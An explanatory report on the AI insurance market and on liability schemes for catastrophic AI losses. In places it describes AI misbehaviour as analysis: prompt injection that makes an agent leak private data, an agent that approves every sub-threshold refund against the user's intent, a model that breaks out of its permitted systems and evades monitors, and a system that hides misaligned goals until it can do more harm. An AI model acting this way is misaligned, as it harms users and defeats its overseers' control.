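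Insurers file these exclusions with state regulators for approval. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state. An insurer that filed the same form in all 49 states may be counted 49 times.

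These figures measure permission to exclude, not how many policies contain an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for the option, but AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. An AIG spokesman has since said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

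CSIS gives a bleaker picture, based on a table of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of policy that marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the Geneva Association adapted that table from one Aon published in 2023, so it can't show the effect of exclusions that began in 2026. Many of the 90 also reflect the fact that different policies normally cover different losses, and insurance for company directors, for example, isn't meant to cover a customer's physical injuries.

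Customers may slow the spread of exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for other insurers. Verisk is considering another optional exclusion, for AI agents.

### Munich Re: a guaranteed level of performance

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. An AI supplier guarantees its customer a level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the supplier has to pay if the model falls short. A company can also insure a model it uses itself. The insurer Mosaic sells a version of aiSure, and its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the performance threshold differs for each model. The podcast Data Science Conversations gives the example of a 99.9% guarantee for software that detects credit card fraud.

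The insurer pays when measured performance falls short of the agreed level, so nobody has to sue or prove negligence first. Suppose the refund agent's supplier guarantees that at most 0.1% of decisions will be wrong, and the two companies check 10,000 random decisions a year. The insurer pays if they find more than ten mistakes. If the true error rate is 0.05%, they should find about five, and the chance of a payout is about 1.4%. If an update raises the error rate to 0.15%, that chance rises to about 88%.

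The insurer is therefore covering the failure of a statistical guarantee. Its experts examine the model before offering cover, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) list two ways such an estimate can go wrong. The mix of inputs can change, as when the retailer takes on many outside sellers. The right answer to the same input can also change, as when the retailer shortens its return period.

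A Munich Re spokesman says the highest limit is $50 million. Mosaic's version initially offers up to €15 million or $15 million, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

### Armilla and Testudo: claims by other people

Armilla's liability policy covers legal costs and damages that result from a model's errors, including hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and some regulatory violations. Armilla is a managing general agent, which sells policies on behalf of the insurers that provide the capital. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Before offering this kind of cover, insurers often run simulated tests to measure the system's error rate.

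Testudo, a British start-up that works with Lloyd's, began selling AI liability cover to medium-sized companies in January 2026. According to the lawsuit data it collects, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. An underwriter can't calculate a claim rate from this figure, because the number of companies using generative AI also grew greatly.

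### AIUC: a policy tied to a standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance together with a certificate. Its policy covers losses from hallucinations, data leaks, intellectual property infringement, harmful or defamatory output, and faulty tool use, according to the newsletter Why You Should Join. Leung and colleagues put the policy's limit at $50 million.

To earn the certificate, an applicant must meet AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC wrote. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the standard has about 50 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Testers attack the agent, and auditors examine the company's procedures. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every quarter. The premium depends on the audit.

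In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the standard as precise enough to audit companies against. But such an audit is not a sound verifier, because it can certify an agent that later breaks the rules. The risk is greater if the supplier replaces the model each month, so that two versions run untested between quarterly tests.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, received the first policy in February 2026. According to AI News, ElevenLabs estimates that agents on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements, and one customer's agent earned the certificate in four weeks. A quick audit keeps the certificate affordable, but it helps the insurer only if careless companies can't pass as quickly.

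AIUC also has an interest in certifying many customers, because it sells them the insurance. An insurer normally pays for the bad risks it accepts, but established insurers back AIUC's policies, so they have good reason to check the standard themselves.

### Cover for wrong refunds

The policy closest to the retailer's needs, from Cowbell, goes on sale on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes it as a product for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers the business's own losses as well as claims by others when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output.

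The list of potential losses includes "misdirected transactions", which seems to fit a refund sent to a stranger's account. It is less clear whether the phrase fits a refund sent to the right customer for a jacket she never returned.

The retailer would need to read the conditions of any AI policy closely. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. The retailer rents a language model that its supplier may replace next month and that nobody can fully explain. Either condition could leave the retailer paying premiums with no cover for the agent.

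### Limits and claims

CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is more than enough for the retailer's refunds, which the proven daily cap limits to $7.3 million a year, though lawsuits could add to the losses. AI cover inside a cyber policy may be much smaller. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

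The retailer can't expect its model supplier to cover a shortfall. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer paid 10 cents for each of 100,000 decisions in that period, the cap would be $10,000. OpenAI and several other suppliers make an exception for intellectual property claims, but refunds seldom lead to such claims.

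The largest AI developers need far more cover than these policies offer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Testudo's chief executive says that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In the report that AIUC led, Trout and colleagues, who hope to sell such cover, argue that insurers could offer companies using AI agents limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and develop common standards.

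No seller of AI insurance in Leung and colleagues' survey has published its claims record. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years at the time of the survey, and Munich Re doesn't report aiSure's losses separately. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the premiums are adequate or how often insurers refuse to pay.

### A map of the market

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats to AI systems with 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, and six exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations, mostly from insurers' public material, and discussed any disagreements. They found express cover in 243 combinations, silent cover in 127 and exclusions in 91. In the other 969, the item didn't deal with the threat or there was too little public evidence.

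They sort the threats into four tiers:

- **Expressly insured:** for example hallucination, copyright infringement and model drift, in which accuracy declines as conditions change.
- **Silent:** for example employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved.
- **Excluded:** threats that some insurers refuse to cover even though others may accept them, such as errors in AI-generated building designs.
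- **Outside conventional insurance:** insecure agent designs, companies' deliberate false claims about their AI, and failures of a model that many policyholders share.

The insecure design in the last tier is an agent that can see private data, read material from untrusted sources and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in that material to make the agent send out the private data. The refund agent has all three features, since it looks up orders, reads customers' messages and replies to them. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers or excludes this design. They recommend removing one of the three features before buying insurance.

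The map measures what insurers advertise. If a product page named "hallucination", the coders counted it as express cover, regardless of the contract's terms. Leung and colleagues accept that this overstates the cover available. Express cover makes up 53% of the combinations in which an item has any stated position, but that share depends on the choice of items, more than half of which are products designed to cover AI. The map also gives a Verisk form that any American insurer can adopt the same weight as one start-up's policy.

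A companion paper compared the map with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly covered model drift, which accounted for none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. This is weak evidence that insurers are covering the wrong threats, because a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news.

### The Berliner criteria

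Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI and, according to its summary, found that generative AI violates three: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS reports this result inconsistently. It once lists loss frequency as a violation, and it puts the number of other criteria under strain at five in one place and six in another.

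The table sets its concerns beside the evidence that the retailer could give an insurer about the refund agent.

| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | Evidence for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Hard to judge without systematic checks | Results from a random sample of decisions |
| Maximum possible loss (violated) | One fault can disrupt many services | Proof of the $20,000 daily cap |
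| Average loss (violated) | Lawsuits and fines can be very large | Proof that no refund reaches $500 |
| Loss frequency | Little past data | Upper bound from testing |
| Information asymmetry (violated) | Insurers can't easily check customers' safeguards | Proofs and test records that an insurer can check |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty makes cover expensive | More test results, which reduce uncertainty |
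| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | The daily cap, which makes a lower limit sufficient |
| Public policy | Output may be harmful or biased | Little, because people have to judge the output |
| Legality | Liability and copyright law are unsettled | None |

The retailer's strongest evidence therefore addresses the area where the Geneva Association finds generative AI weakest. A proven cap gives otherwise open-ended refund losses a known maximum, though it doesn't limit the cost of a lawsuit over what the agent writes. The Geneva Association also considers older AI systems with narrow tasks fairly insurable, which supports Xu and colleagues' case for insuring agents in defined roles.

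The Geneva Association calls its own assessment subjective, and Leung and colleagues reach a more favourable one. In their version of the test, hallucination meets all six criteria. But their reasoning is partly circular. They count the maximum loss as bounded because policies have limits, and pricing as feasible because several insurers already offer a price. Their criteria also leave out adverse selection, which is half of the information problem that worries the association.

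### No cover for alignment as such

Each policy described here covers losses from a specified event, and none insures alignment itself. Some of these events are much easier to rule out in advance than others.

| Insured event | Policy | What the retailer can establish beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate exceeds a guaranteed level | aiSure | A statistical bound, while requests stay similar |
| Agent acts without a required approval | Cowbell | A proof about the software around the model |
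| Agent leaks private data | AIUC, Cowbell | A proof, but only for data the agent never receives |
| False reply leads to a legal claim | Armilla, AIUC | Test results, with people judging the replies |
| Output infringes copyright | AIUC | Very little, because a court may have to decide |

Cover for unapproved actions would be useful even if the retailer has a proof that they can't happen, because one of the proof's assumptions could fail. For instance, an employee could give the agent a second route to the payment tool.

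The market comes closest to insuring alignment with the "society" heading of AIUC-1. According to arc42's *AIUC-1*, this heading concerns whether an agent's behaviour fits social norms, ethics and regulation. But it is part of the test for a certificate, and an owner could not claim for an agent that fell short of it without causing a loss.

Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that agents may follow instructions literally but against the user's intent, according to Bloomberg Law. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to clear a backlog of complaints, and the agent approves every request below $100, the amount at which it would need a human's permission. The agent has not exceeded its authority, and no customer will sue. A guarantee like aiSure's could still pay because the error rate would jump, and nobody would have to establish what the agent was trying to do.

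## Correlated and catastrophic losses

If an agent wrongly approves every customer claim below $100, one retailer loses a limited amount, which an insurer can absorb. But if the error comes from an update to a model that 10,000 insured retailers rent, all of them will file insurance claims in the same week.

### Why selling more policies does not help

Xu and colleagues give a formula for this kind of risk, which actuaries call a common shock. Client i's loss in a year is

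Yᵢ = (1 − Z) × Aᵢ + Z × Bᵢ

where Aᵢ is the client's loss in an ordinary year and Bᵢ is its loss in a year when the shared model fails. Z is 1 if the model fails, which has probability q, and 0 otherwise. Every client has the same Z. As the insurer sells more policies, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) approaches

q(1 − q) × (E[B] − E[A])²

where E stands for the average. Good and bad luck among individual clients cancels out in a large pool, but this remainder doesn't depend on the number of policies.

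Suppose the shared model has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure costs every client $1 million. In a year without a failure, a client loses $1,000 on average. The mean loss per policy is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or about $11,000. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $999,000, or about $99,400. The table compares this pool with one that has no shared failure, assuming the $1,000 average comes from a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

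| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared failure | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,950 | $99,900 |
| 100 | $995 | $99,400 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $99,400 |

At the fair premium, an insurer with 10,000 of these policies collects about $110 million a year. In 99 years out of 100 it pays out about $10 million, and in the remaining year it owes $10 billion. If it saved the whole surplus, it would need a century to build up $10 billion, and the model has a 63% chance of failing before then.

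The insurer therefore has to hold outside capital, and the customer pays for it. Under Xu and colleagues' premium formula, with the same loadings as before (θ at 5% and λ at 0.3), a policy costs about $1,400 in the pool without a shared failure. With the shared failure, losses in the worst 5% of years average about $201,000 per policy, and the premium rises to about $72,000. Only about $10,500 of that increase comes from higher expected losses.

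Spreading clients over several models helps somewhat. If three models each serve a third of the clients and fail independently, the standard deviation falls to about $57,000. An insurer can't spread its clients much further, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run, so an insurer may not know how its clients are spread. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of an upstream model for now, which leaves the retailer with the loss.

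Limiting the damage at each client helps more. If every client has the proven cap of $20,000 a day on refunds, and staff notice the faulty update within five days, each client loses at most $100,000 in refunds instead of $1 million, and the standard deviation falls to about $9,850. The cap works for all the clients at once because its proof doesn't rely on any assumptions about the model. But if they all bought the same gateway software, a false assumption in its proof would also affect all of them.

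### More than anyone can pay

Some losses would exceed the combined capital of all insurers. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In the filing, which National Law Review quotes, the company warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to get any cover for certain AI liabilities.

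This warning is a legal disclosure, not an estimate. Companies that sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of, and risks take up nearly a third of Anthropic's filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But past disasters suggest that the warning is reasonable. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, Trout writes, and insurers responded by restricting terrorism cover or leaving the market. Trout and colleagues compare an AI-enabled biological attack to COVID-19, whose direct health-related losses in the United States alone exceeded $10 trillion.

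Developers couldn't pay such a sum either. OpenAI has considered paying for lawsuits out of roughly $60 billion of investors' money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion, but most of that value depends on expected future profits, which a catastrophe would probably wipe out.

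Lawyers call a company **judgment-proof** if it can't pay what a court might order it to pay. Such a company has too little reason to prevent very large losses. Suppose a developer has $50 billion that a court could seize, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure costing $800 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The measure would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $250 million a year, and it wouldn't buy the measure if it cared only about money.

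Competition may make this worse. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, since they will spend the least time on precautions.

### Layered cover with a public backstop

The usual precedent for insuring such losses is nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear operators at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover, in which ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. If an accident cost $20 billion, the government would pay about $6.5 billion.

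Europe has a smaller version under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists its minimum layers as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar regime for AI developers. It would apply to events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault, and they could sue only the developer, so several insurers would not have to prepare for the same claim against different companies. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which a higher cap would probably discourage development without making developers more careful.

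In the example of the $800 million safety measure, insurance up to a $200 billion cap would change the developer's decision. The measure would cut the insurer's expected payout by $1 billion a year, so a premium that reflected this would save the developer more than the measure costs. To offer that premium, the insurer would have to check that the developer had adopted the measure. A measure that cost $2 billion would still not pay for itself, although society would gain from it.

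Insurers have no claims record on which to base such a premium. Trout expects them to use causal risk modelling, as nuclear insurers do, which means estimating the chance of each step towards a disaster and multiplying those chances together. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a model tries to break out of its permitted systems, a 1 in 20 chance that the monitors miss the attempt, and a 1 in 50 chance that the last barrier fails. The yearly chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000, and the fair premium for $200 billion of cover is $20 million.

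Engineers can test each step separately, which is much easier than waiting for a disaster. But a model that can fool the monitors may also be better at getting past the last barrier. If such a model has a 1 in 5 chance of getting past it, the fair premium is $200 million.

The public layer is harder to price. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) reports that the American government charged nuclear plants for its indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. An operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant, so the fee gave it no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout and colleagues report that the system has nevertheless earned the government a modest net income. This income is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because the United States has never had an accident like Chernobyl.

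CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for correlated AI losses and phase it in, starting with a national database of AI incidents. The database would supply some of the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. This would help with frequent, moderate losses but would provide little information about a disaster that has never happened.

The nuclear layers would also have to be much larger for AI. With the current layers, insurers and the industry would together pay $13.5 billion of a $1 trillion disaster, and the government would pay the rest, almost 99%. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also notes that people may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. A release of radiation has an obvious source, but if terrorists use a chatbot's advice together with three textbooks and a stolen sample, it's much less clear whether the developer's policy should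 pay.

### Damages for near misses

A court can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding punitive damages in cases of smaller accidents. The developer would then pay in advance for the risk of a disaster too large to compensate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes the kind of case Weil has in mind, in which an AI system reveals that its goals differ from its users' but does only limited harm before someone shuts it down or retrains it. A system better at judging its situation might have waited for a chance to do far more harm.

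Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. It also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident that reveals the same fault. To make the developer expect to pay $1 billion, the court has to award $10 billion after the small accident. The court bases the award on its estimate of the risk, so it doesn't need a record of past catastrophes.

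The method fails when warnings are rare. If the chance of the small accident is 1 in 1,000, the award has to be $1 trillion, which the developer can't pay either. Weil accepts that his scheme would not work well with few warning shots, and that it can deter a large disaster only if there are related accidents that are smaller and more likely.

He also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he suggests that the award should be higher the more the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and low if they would only have hidden the problem.

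In the paper on uninsurable risks, Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary so much that a developer might do better to spend money on good lawyers than on safety. The second objection is serious, because one jury could easily put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, and their awards would differ by a factor of 1,000.

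### Mutual pools

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Shipowners founded their first mutual club in 1855, after a new British law exposed them to liabilities that ordinary insurers refused to cover. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026) that 12 such clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million. They jointly buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion and have agreed to share larger claims up to about $9 billion.

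A mutual doesn't need to price risk as accurately as other insurers because its members share large losses after they happen, paying the difference if premiums were too low. Members also have a reason to watch each other, since a careless shipowner costs all of them money.

Afroze proposes mutual pools for companies that make or use AI agents, beginning with finance, healthcare and personnel decisions. Membership would be compulsory for large users, such as any organisation that makes more than 10,000 employment decisions a year with AI. This would keep safer companies from leaving. Contributions would depend on how widely a member uses AI and on its safety practices. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that.

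Sharing losses works for ships because they seldom sink at the same time, but a fault in a widely used AI model would hit banks, hospitals and employers in the same week. Suppose the fault costs each of three pools $500 million. Each pool pays the first $50 million of its own loss, and the three split the remaining $1.35 billion equally. Each then pays another $450 million, for a total of $500 million, the same as it would have paid without sharing.

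Trout favours a mutual of AI developers, which partly avoids this problem because a disaster at one developer need not mean a disaster at the others. A precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of American electricity companies, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. Trout writes that when one company ignored the body's warnings, the body raised them with the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

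But only a handful of leading AI developers could share a loss. If five of them could each contribute $50 billion, the mutual could pay $250 billion, a quarter of the damage in the $1 trillion example. A catastrophe at one company might also turn the public and investors against the whole industry, and so reduce what the other four could contribute.

Some of the missing capital could come from catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster occurs. The interest investors demand serves as a price for the risk, even if no such disaster has ever happened. Trout and colleagues warn that investors would know much less about the risk than the developers do, so someone would still have to assess it at considerable cost. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

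### Charges based on forecasts

In the paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would leave each developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. Trout would also pay everyone in the survey using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

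Suppose the question is whether the chance of a disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000. The experts typically predict that 20% will answer "yes", but 30% do. A "yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. This scoring encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes "yes" will expect that answer to be more common than other people predict, and so to score well.

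The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their estimates can still be wrong. For a $10 trillion disaster, the fee is $100 million if they put the chance at 1 in 100,000 per training run, and $10 billion if they put it at 1 in 1,000. Experience is unlikely to show in time which estimate is right, since by the 3/n rule it would take about 3,000 training runs without a disaster to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

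Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with a matching rule that favours projects several developers support. If four companies each give a project $1 million, the government raises the total to $16 million, but if a single company gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. (The total is the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots.)

If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to make or pay a claim. Trout acknowledges that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. For those risks the fee is a tax, as he also describes it, and can only help by making developers more careful beforehand. Anyone who wanted to compensate people for bearing such a risk would have to pay them in advance. The fee can still be worthwhile without a payout, just as a pollution tax can reduce pollution even if none of the money goes to the people who breathe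 it. Bloomberg Law similarly concludes that insurance might be largely irrelevant to civilisation-scale harm, but adds that most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic.

### Whether insurers make developers safer

Most of these schemes assume that whoever bears the risk will push developers to reduce it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt this because of the record of cyber insurance. Trout disagrees with them but describes some of the same failings. Cyber insurers long relied on yearly questionnaires filled in by customers. After an attack, insurers sometimes provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because written findings could be used as evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit but made the next attack harder to prevent. CSIS adds that the cyber market took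 about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

Liability insurance also has little effect where there is little liability. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made some AI developers liable for harm. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law he signed a year later requires reports from developers instead and limits financial penalties.

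Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if more companies had to buy AI insurance. He says that he did the research for his 2025 paper before he joined and that AIUC didn't fund it. His two 2024 papers also predate the job.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. There must also be room to improve safety. Insurance adds little when a product injures the company's own customers, because the company already loses sales. Companies have much weaker reasons to take care when their products could harm millions of strangers, especially if they are judgment-proof or racing competitors.

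The insurer must also gain from making its customers safer. When insurers compete, one that funds safety research also helps its rivals, and one that imposes strict rules may lose customers to a more lenient insurer. A single specialised insurer or mutual avoids both problems. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes only, which would bar developers from using pure captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company). He considers a broad requirement to buy ordinary AI cover worse, and he doesn't expect the better arrangement to arise without government action.

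So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff draw on a market in which many insurers compete for many customers, and Trout's conditions imply that such a market will do little for safety. Trout's best example is nuclear power, where serious incidents have fallen more than tenfold. He gives insurers much of the credit, but government inspectors were in the same plants throughout, and it's hard to separate their effect from that of the insurers.

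Trout also argues that even crude premiums would help. If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones and charges by the size of the model, developers will build fewer large models. But a developer that spends $800 million a year on a safety measure will pay the same premium as one that spends nothing.
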